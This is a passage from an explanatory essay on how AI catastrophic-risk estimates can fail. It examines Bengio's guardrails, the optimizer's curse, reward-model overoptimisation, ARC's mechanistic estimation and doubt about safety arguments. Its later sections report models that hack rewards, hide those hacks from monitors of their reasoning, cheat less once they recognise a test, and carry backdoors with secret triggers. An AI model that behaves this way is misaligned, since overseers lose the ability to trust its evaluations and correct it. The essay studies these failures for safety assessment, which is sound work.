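The 5% estimate may still be calibrated, but a guardrail has to decide about this one case. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They require plausibility because, with enough theories, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action.

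To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and uses a cutoff α between 0 and 1. A theory is plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. In the chemical plant example, if α is 1%, the theory that predicts an explosion is plausible, so the guardrail blocks the change. If α is 10% and that theory ranks last, it is not plausible, so the guardrail allows the change.

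Their main bound (Proposition 4.5) is

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof has four steps:

1. If the true theory generates the data, then 1 divided by its posterior probability does not rise on average.
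2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. In general, its chance of ever reaching 1/δ times that value is at most δ.
3. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. This is more than α, so the true theory always stays plausible.
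4. The highest prediction in a set that includes the true theory is at least as high as the true theory's own prediction.

The bound doesn't require independent data or a fixed distribution, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. However, the true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and the developer must know a lower limit on that probability to choose α. The bound also assumes exact posterior probabilities.

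Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the harm that theory predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true risk. But they don't give a rate of convergence, so a developer can't tell from this result how much data is enough.

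The main bound requires the guardrail to consider even very unlikely theories. If 1,024 theories start out equally likely, each has a prior probability of about 0.1%. If δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 5 in 100,000. Before any data arrive, all 1,024 theories count as plausible, so the guardrail uses the worst of them. Even when one theory has nearly all the posterior probability, another still counts as plausible until the odds against it reach about 20,000 to 1. With a million equally likely theories, the odds would have to reach 20 million to 1.

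### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms" and receives a reward. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with some of 10 possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent isn't told which features are valuable. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of valuable features, so the agent has 1,024 theories. It starts by treating them as equally likely and learns from the rewards.

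If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set this level close to the best arm's expected average reward, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. They meant this to represent cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

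An experiment over 10,000 episodes compared the cautious guardrail with one that averages over theories and one given the true theory. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but reward was low. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

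The caution at low α is unsurprising. If two theories differ by one point about an arm's average reward, it takes about 20 pulls of that arm on average, which is most of an episode, for the odds against the false theory to reach 20,000 to 1. Even knowing the true theory does not prevent harm if the limit is too loose. With a limit of 10% per step, an agent that always takes a 10% risk has a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps.

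The researchers also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With 1,024 theories, the theorem guarantees this with probability 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α reaches about 1 in 1,000. At larger values of α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low. The overall record was good because of the less dangerous actions, and it hid the failures that mattered most. Average coverage in conformal prediction can hide failures in the same way.

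The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious guardrail makes a better trade-off than averaging. The comparison also favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden list from the distribution that the agent used as its prior, which makes averaging calibrated. The case for caution is stronger when nobody is sure of the prior, but the experiment didn't test that.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

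A guardrail for real AI systems would need theories about much more than ten arms. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, an approach that trains a neural network to estimate the probability of any factual statement in ordinary language, including statements about future harm. They worry that models trained to imitate people or win their approval may acquire goals, and that a predictor with goals might lie about harm.

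The training data would distinguish facts from claims. Measurements, computed results and proved statements would count as facts. Most other text would be recorded as someone's claim, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The predictor would learn that the society made the claim and separately estimate whether it is true. When asked whether an action will cause harm, the predictor should therefore estimate whether it will, rather than imitate what a person would say.

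Training must also never reward or select a predictor because of what its predictions bring about. Even an accurate predictor can steer outcomes, since a prediction can make itself true. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the forecast influences the direction. If the predictor gives a 60% chance of a move up, the chance becomes 60%, and the same is true of any forecast from 25% to 75%. A predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above 10. Its forecasts would be accurate, and they would keep the number close to 10.

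Bengio and colleagues rule out such strategies with a symmetry condition. If the prior treats two possible futures alike, the predictor must treat them alike. In this example, a predictor that pulls the number towards 10 from one side must pull it equally towards −10 from the other, so it cannot hold the number near 10. It could still hold the number near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bayesian updating satisfies the condition exactly, but a network in training will not, so they require only that the training process itself favours neither future. They admit this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not analysed how much protection it gives in realistic settings.

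In use, the predictor also acts as a guardrail on its own answers. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. The difference is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). An increase of 0.7 raises a 1% risk to about 2%, and a 10% risk to about 18%. A fixed threshold therefore permits larger absolute increases when the situation is already dangerous. The method also relies on withholding an answer being safe, which it may not be for someone who needs urgent medical advice.

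### From reality to the posterior to the network

The 2026 paper distinguishes three sets of probabilities:

- *P*\* is the true distribution, which describes how the world actually works.
- *P*ₙ is the posterior that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold after *n* observations.
- *Q* is the output of the trained network, which approximates *P*ₙ.

The gap between true and estimated risk is therefore the sum of two gaps, one between *P*\* and *P*ₙ and another between *P*ₙ and *Q*. Suppose an action has a true risk of 20%, the posterior gives 3% because the data contain little about the hazard, and the network outputs 1%. Of the 19 percentage points between truth and estimate, 17 come from the posterior and 2 from the network. More training could raise the output to 3%, but only better data or a better prior could bring it close to 20%.

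The safety theorem does not cover the larger of these gaps. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They calculate this increase using *P*ₙ, not *P*\*, so a predictor that misses a hazard can count as safe if *P*ₙ misses it too. They say their theorems don't establish whether *P*ₙ detects the relevant hazards. They also exclude misuse, harm from honest and uncoordinated mistakes due to limited data or computation, and attacks through the queries.

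Even a perfect copy of *P*ₙ could fail to keep the total risk within the limit, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and many small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, the log-odds would rise by 10, turning a risk of one in a million into about 2%. The safety argument therefore also has to assume that a guardrail using *P*ₙ itself would keep the total increase within the limit. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume this for each harm and each use.

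### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

If that assumption holds and training makes *Q* equal to *P*ₙ, the guarded system is as safe as the ideal one. This follows easily, but it holds only in the limit of infinite training. The main theorem covers every stage of training, including the point where a developer stops.

The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from *P*ₙ. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are random and untrained. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction in any band. At every stage of training,

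probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof is short. In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the overall fraction can't be higher. If one in a billion untrained predictors in the worst band is dangerous, and training raises the fraction at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could raise the fraction a billionfold, the bound would be 100%, which provides no guarantee.

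Bengio and colleagues prove this inequality but only argue that the two factors are small. They argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users. To allow this harm, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

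They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, though, the fraction could be much larger. A predictor that fails to recognise emotional dependence might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason, just as separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. If every predictor that made one of the errors made them all, the fraction would be 1%. Such a predictor would count as dangerous even without a hidden goal, because the definition depends only on its outputs and their effects.

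The argument about *C*_bad is that we should not expect training to favour dangerous predictors, because it never rewards them for the consequences of their predictions. Training could still favour them by accident if they tended to share a feature that it does reward. An appendix gives a more detailed bound for each band, but it relies on further assumptions about how rare dangerous patterns are.

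Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would show that *R*_shell is not small, but failing to find any would not show that it is small. Sampling untrained networks would not help much either, because the low-loss bands are the ones that matter for a finished predictor, and untrained networks almost never fall in them.

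### Objections and replies

Both of Bengio's proposals need a prior that gives the true theory a probability above zero. Otherwise, no cutoff α is low enough for the 2024 bound to apply. To meet this requirement, the 2026 proposal includes every theory that can be expressed in language, mathematics or computer code, and gives shorter theories more weight. This makes it plausible that the prior includes a correct theory, but it would make the 2024 guardrail far more cautious. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write, or about 125 characters of plain text, has a prior probability of around 1 in 10³⁰¹. With δ at 0.05, α would have to be below about 1 in 10³⁰².

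With such a low cutoff, the guardrail would have to account for very strange theories. "Everything so far has been safe, but the next action will be a disaster" is short and fits any safe record. Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2024 that some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data there is. They suggested that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, but left open how to limit the overcaution.

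Another objection is that the learner is trained only on records of harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them. If the records are ever wrong, the theory about records will fit the data better. An agent could then make its actions look safe by tampering with the records.

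The 2024 paper partly answers this. If α is low enough, both theories are very likely to stay plausible until the records first fail. The guardrail uses the more pessimistic of the two, so it can block the first attempt to tamper if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. This doesn't help if the records fail for another reason, such as a broken sensor. The 2026 design adds the distinction between facts and claims, which should help when a false report of safety conflicts with other evidence. It helps less if the faulty record comes from a sensor whose readings the system treats as facts.

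A network might also represent a danger internally without revealing it in its answers. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. These estimates feed into the final answer, and training penalises inconsistencies between them. If the predictor internally represented someone's plan to misuse an answer, for example, that plan should appear among the statements, where people could check it.

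Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because some knowledge may never appear as a statement. They argue that the safety theorem does not require a full solution. A predictor that hides a danger can cause serious harm only by making particular errors on many questions, and they expect such predictors to be rare. This argument depends on the same unproved claims about *R*_shell and *C*_bad.

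Finally, nobody can compute the posterior exactly for theories this rich. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed training networks to approximate it, and listed the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the chance that an agent learns to exploit them. The 2026 paper argues that such errors do not by themselves give the predictor an incentive to influence the world, and recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. The margins would have to reflect the size of the error, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

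The paper proves that with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident when *P*ₙ is not. But the proof assumes that *Q* converges to *P*ₙ on the questions people ask, which is most of what a sceptic would doubt. "Rarely" also refers to an average over those questions, so the exceptions could all be questions about catastrophic actions.

The Scientist AI predictor is still a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting data into facts and claims but has no finished algorithm for doing so. The plan also avoids starting from an existing language model, so developers could not simply convert one they already have. The paper does suggest fine-tuning an existing model on the new kind of data as an experiment, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

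## What happens when a system is optimised against the estimate?

A developer can use a predictor of harm as a final check, to choose among candidate systems, or to train a system until its estimated risk is low. The last two uses tend to make the estimate too low for the resulting system, even if the estimator was right on average beforehand.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the simplest version of the problem, in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In one of its examples, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the person who picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Picking the highest estimate creates the bias, because that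 estimate probably had an error in its favour. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of the paper's figures.

### Choosing the safest-looking of 100 systems

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate systems and measures risk on a log10 scale, where −4 means 1 in 10,000 and −5 means 1 in 100,000. The true risks follow a normal distribution with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimator's errors are also normal, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

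The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest estimate is therefore about −5.8, or 1 in 600,000. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences in risk and half from error, so only half of this system's apparent advantage is real. Its expected true value is about −4.9, or 1 in 77,000, which is nearly eight times the estimated risk. If a regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000, the chosen system's estimated risk is well below the limit, but its true risk is above the limit about 62% of the time.

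The gap grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Lowest estimate | Expected true value for that system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 10 | −5.1 | −4.5 |
| 100 | −5.8 | −4.9 |
| 10,000 | −6.7 | −5.4 |

A wider search does find a safer system here, but the estimate improves twice as fast as the system does.

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustments as the remedy. In this example, the adjustment moves each estimate halfway back to the population average:

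adjusted estimate = −4 + ½ × (raw estimate + 4).

The ½ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. For the chosen system, the adjusted estimate is about −4.9. The adjustment gives a system's expected true value given its raw estimate, and if the systems are independent, the other 99 estimates add no information about that system. The adjusted estimates are therefore right on average for all 100 systems, whatever the raw estimates turn out to be, so a choice based only on those estimates cannot introduce a bias.

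The raw estimates have the weaker property of being right on average among systems with the same true risk, but not among systems with the same estimate. The developer sees only the estimate, not the true risk.

To make the adjustment, the developer has to know the population's average and spread. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) reports that Smith and Winkler, and a similar paper published a year later, used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such quantities from the whole set of options. If the 100 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71 and the developer knows that the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the real differences must have a standard deviation of about 0.5. But the developer can't learn the size of the error from one estimate per system.

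The adjusted figure of 1 in 77,000 is also an average of logarithms. The chosen system's average probability of harm is higher, about 1 in 52,000, because the cases where it is riskier than expected raise the average more than the safer cases lower it.

### Where the adjustment stops working

The adjustment fails if the search reaches systems outside the population for which the developer calibrated the estimator. Suppose a new training method produces systems with an average of −3 instead of −4. If one of these systems has a raw estimate of −5.8, its expected true value is about −4.4, but the old formula still gives −4.9, which understates the risk by a factor of three.

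The error can be much larger if the developer searches by modifying a system. Suppose the developer keeps every modification that lowers the estimate, and all of them affect only the features that the estimator measures. The true value stays at −4 while the raw estimate falls to −8. The adjusted estimate is −6, which understates the risk by a factor of 100. The formula counts half of any difference between estimates as a difference in risk, but these modifications don't change the risk at all.

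The adjustment also fails if the search uses information that the estimator lacks. Suppose two training methods are equally common among systems with an adjusted estimate of −4.5. Systems trained with the more expensive method have a true value of −5, and those trained with the cheaper method have a true value of −4. The estimator doesn't record the method, so −4.5 is right on average. A developer who always picks the cheaper method gets a risk about three times the estimate, even though the estimator is still calibrated for the population.

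### Training against a learned score

Developers train many language models to get high scores from a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Training searches far more widely than someone choosing among 100 finished systems. If training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

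Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect of optimising against an estimate in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

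In one of their experiments, the language model wrote *n* responses and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. They found that the gain in the gold score approximately followed

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance *d* measures how far the selection has changed the distribution of responses, and *d*² is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If quality peaked when the researchers kept the best of 100 responses, they would have to keep the best of about 5 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point.

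In the example with 100 systems, a wider search always found a safer system. A wider search can instead lead to a more dangerous choice if a few candidates exploit a flaw in the estimator. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has an estimated risk of −8 (1 in 100 million) but a true risk of −2 (1 in 100). When the developer chooses from 10 candidates, the chosen system's true risk averages about −4.5, and with 100 it averages −4.6. With 1,000 the average rises to −3.2, and with 10,000 it is −2.0, because the developer almost always finds a candidate that exploits the flaw. The Bayesian adjustment doesn't change the choice, since it leaves the candidates in the same order.

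The effects can also spread beyond the tasks with the faulty score. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means getting a high training score without doing the task as intended. Models that learned to do this on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect outside production training. An assessor who knows that a model learned to exploit its rewards should therefore distrust older estimates of its behaviour on other tasks too.

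### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning in one training run.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training. But solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

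An assessor who estimated hacking from how often the model discussed it would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the penalty made certain words less likely and the model could leave them out without changing its solution.

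In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalised run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Dragan and Popa present the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

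How much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning also depends on how well the model can control what it writes there. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this control didn't exist yet.

### Models that recognise tests

A simple test-based estimator ignores whether the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it detects a test and 20% of the time otherwise. It detects 90% of tests and never misclassifies real use as a test. The measured failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, while the failure rate in real use is 20%.

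peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in only 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% without it and 53% with it.

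On a larger benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In the remaining cases, which at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader, Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code in ways that changed what its solution did. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, but cheats less in environments it can recognise as traps. The work took only a couple of days. The 34% rate came from an environment that was an obvious trap, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats in real use.

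Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in production when they came across something like a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations, so the tests overstated how often the agents would go wrong in production.

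The gaps probably arose because models misjudged what the tests were for. They were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change in performance when they told an agent only that it was being evaluated. When they also stated a purpose, performance changed substantially, in one direction if the purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

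This may partly explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line stated that the model was being tested and strongly hinted at the test's purpose. It also means an assessor can't correct for test recognition by always raising the estimated risk. The correction depends on what the model believes the test is measuring, and some models may not state that belief.

OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production directly. This is a sensible check for behaviour that occurs often enough to measure. It can't show whether a model would behave differently in situations that have never arisen in production, and assessors most need an estimate of catastrophic risk for such situations.

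### Keeping an estimator out of training

One response to all these problems is to keep some estimators out of training and selection. If the developer in the first example takes a second, independent measurement of the chosen system, that measurement will average −4.9, the expected true value, because its errors did not affect the selection. But if the two measurements share half of their error variance, the second will average about −5.3. Two reward models trained on ratings from the same people may share errors too.

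A held-back estimator is also more useful for rejecting systems than for improving them. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a dangerous model, and a check detects 90% of those with no false alarms. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again, 2.4% of the approved models will be dangerous. If the developer instead trains each failed model until it passes, and half of them learn to pass while remaining dangerous, 11% of the approved models will be dangerous.

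The 2.4% figure depends on each new training run being independent of earlier check results. In practice, a developer who sees a model fail will change the training method and run the check again. After enough rounds, the developer has optimised the method against the check, even though no model was trained on it. Retraining a frontier model from scratch is also expensive, which makes it tempting to keep training the failed model instead.

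OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Using several methods helps most when they have different weaknesses. Google's accident shows that a developer also has to verify that the training process has no access to the evidence that monitors depend on.

### Choosing by the worst plausible value

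Another reply is to use a pessimistic estimate, such as a 95% upper limit. In the example with 100 systems, each system's limit is its raw estimate plus 0.82, which is about −4.95 for the chosen system. That system's true value is above the limit about 57% of the time, because the 95% applies to a system that nobody selected for its low estimate.

To cover all 100 systems at once with 95% confidence, the developer has to add about 1.65. The limit for the chosen system is then −4.1, or about 1 in 13,000. The 95% confidence holds whichever system the developer chooses and requires no assumption about the population. The cautious guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 has the same advantage, since its main bound covers every action at once, including any that an agent picks because the estimated harm is low.

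Pessimism also changes which system looks best when some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose one system has an estimate of −5.5 with a standard error of 1, and another has an estimate of −5.0 with a standard error of 0.2. The first system's estimate is lower, but its 95% upper limit is −3.9, compared with −4.7 for the second, so a cautious developer picks the second system.

If the errors are normally distributed, the extra margin grows slowly as the search widens. Even for a billion candidates, the developer would have to add only about 3.2. But a search that wide is likely to find flaws that produce much larger errors than a normal distribution would predict. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 had an estimate that was too low by 6, and no margin based on the ordinary errors would have covered it.

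### Training on a mechanistic estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to make training against an estimate safe rather than avoid it. ARC plans to estimate the probability of catastrophe mechanistically and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

Wu and Hilton explain that if the estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce it. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. A model trained against one search method often remains vulnerable to others. Estimates that extrapolate from a model's activations don't depend on finding failures, so training against them could reduce risks that no search has uncovered.

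But training can also exploit a mechanistic estimate. Suppose a model fails only when two internal features are both active. Each is independently active 1% of the time, so the estimator correctly multiplies the two rates to get 1 in 10,000. Training then makes each feature half as common but always active at the same time as the other. If the estimator still treats them as independent, its estimate falls to 1 in 40,000, while the true risk rises to 1 in 200. To correct the estimate, someone has to notice the new correlation and supply it to the estimator.

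Obfuscation, the cryptographic scrambling of programs, could make it impossible to find such connections by analysing the finished weights. For example, two models could behave identically, except that one causes a catastrophe when it receives a secret 256-bit code. Testing can't realistically find the code. If both models are also obfuscated, no feasible analysis of their weights can tell them apart, so any practical estimator that uses only the weights must assign them nearly the same risk.

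This problem can arise even if nobody deliberately obfuscates a model. If a developer trains against an estimator that analyses only finished weights, training favours any weights with a low risk estimate, including those whose dangers the estimator can't detect. We don't know whether ordinary training would ever produce anything like cryptographic obfuscation, but the possibility of such obfuscation rules out a method that works for all weights.

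ARC therefore wants to observe the model during training. An observer who saw the secret code enter the weights would know about it, even if nobody could recover it later. Whenever the model learned a new fact or rule, ARC would also give it to the estimator. For example, a model might discover that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. The estimator could account for the harm in a plan to use those chemicals only if it had received that fact during training. In his overview of ARC's work, Winer loosely accepts a comparison between this approach and training a second model that is known to be honest.

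It is not clear what form this information should take. The game-playing system AlphaZero was trained without data from human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights. That description is short, but someone would have to repeat the whole training run to use it. Winer suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run.

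Most of the plan has not been demonstrated. Cumulant propagation is accurate only on average over random weights, and training against its estimate would search for weights where the estimate is inaccurate. A developer who chooses the lowest of many estimates does the same. Winer says continued failure to understand even simple examples of learned structure would be a "huge red flag".

The plan also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward or prevent, which Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's work. Wu and Hilton suggest a developer could define "writes buggy code" by asking another language model whether the code has bugs. A perfect estimator would then measure how often the second model answers yes, and training against it could teach the first model to write bugs that the second one misses. ARC hopes to detect cases where a model gets a good result for the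 wrong reasons, for example by tampering with the cameras that record the result. Nobody has yet turned that hope into a precise conjecture.

Researchers could test the central step on a small scale by training one of the models in Wu and Hilton's benchmark to lower the estimated probability of a particular output, then counting how often that output still appears.

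## How should doubt about the argument itself be counted?

A safety argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and its estimate does not allow for that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that does. Let *X* be the event that the harm occurs, and let *A* mean that the argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(*X* | *A*), the probability of harm if its own argument is sound. A decision-maker needs

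P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's estimate.

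A lower estimate would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. The correction matters much less when the estimate is high. If a report put the risk at 10%, the same reader's total would be 9.9%.

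One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean the risk is lower than estimated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but an estimate of 1 in a billion leaves almost no room for the true figure to be lower.

### Where the two extra numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues first use how often journals retract papers to estimate the chance of a flaw. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000 in a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of flaws should be higher. But a safety case for an AI model is not much like a biomedical paper, so an assessor who uses this figure has to defend the choice of reference class.

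The assessor can instead divide the argument into its background theory, the model of the particular situation, and the calculations. The chance that the argument is sound is then

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

For a conformal guarantee, an assessor might be 99.99% sure of the probability theory, 95% sure that the calibration cases resemble those in use, and 99% sure of the code. The chance of a flaw is then about 6%, and most of it comes from doubt about the calibration cases.

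Each kind of failure has happened before. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using physics that did not yet include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the result. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that 1–2% of administrations involve a wrong dose, and Ord and colleagues consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

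Small chances of error add up over a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists estimated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

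That argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held. The formula has to include the risk *given* a flaw because a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

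The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was only 1 in 10,000. The chance of destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

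An assessor could start from the risk they would have estimated without the argument. This works badly if some flaws are much more dangerous than others. Suppose the 1% chance of a flaw in an AI safety case consists of a 0.9% chance of a harmless slip, which leaves the risk at 1 in a million, and a 0.1% chance that the model recognises tests and hides dangerous behaviour, which raises the risk to 10%. The total is about 1 in 10,000, ten times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the rarer flaw, because hiding dangerous behaviour both invalidates the tests and makes the model dangerous.

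An assessor who doesn't know how likely harm would be if the argument were flawed could assume that harm would be certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies a related problem, in which an expert makes a claim about a failure probability without being certain of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example of such a claim, that a coding agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If assessors are 99% sure of this claim and know nothing about the remaining 1%, the total risk could be as high as about 1%. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 10,000, their doubt would also have to be below 1 in 10,000.

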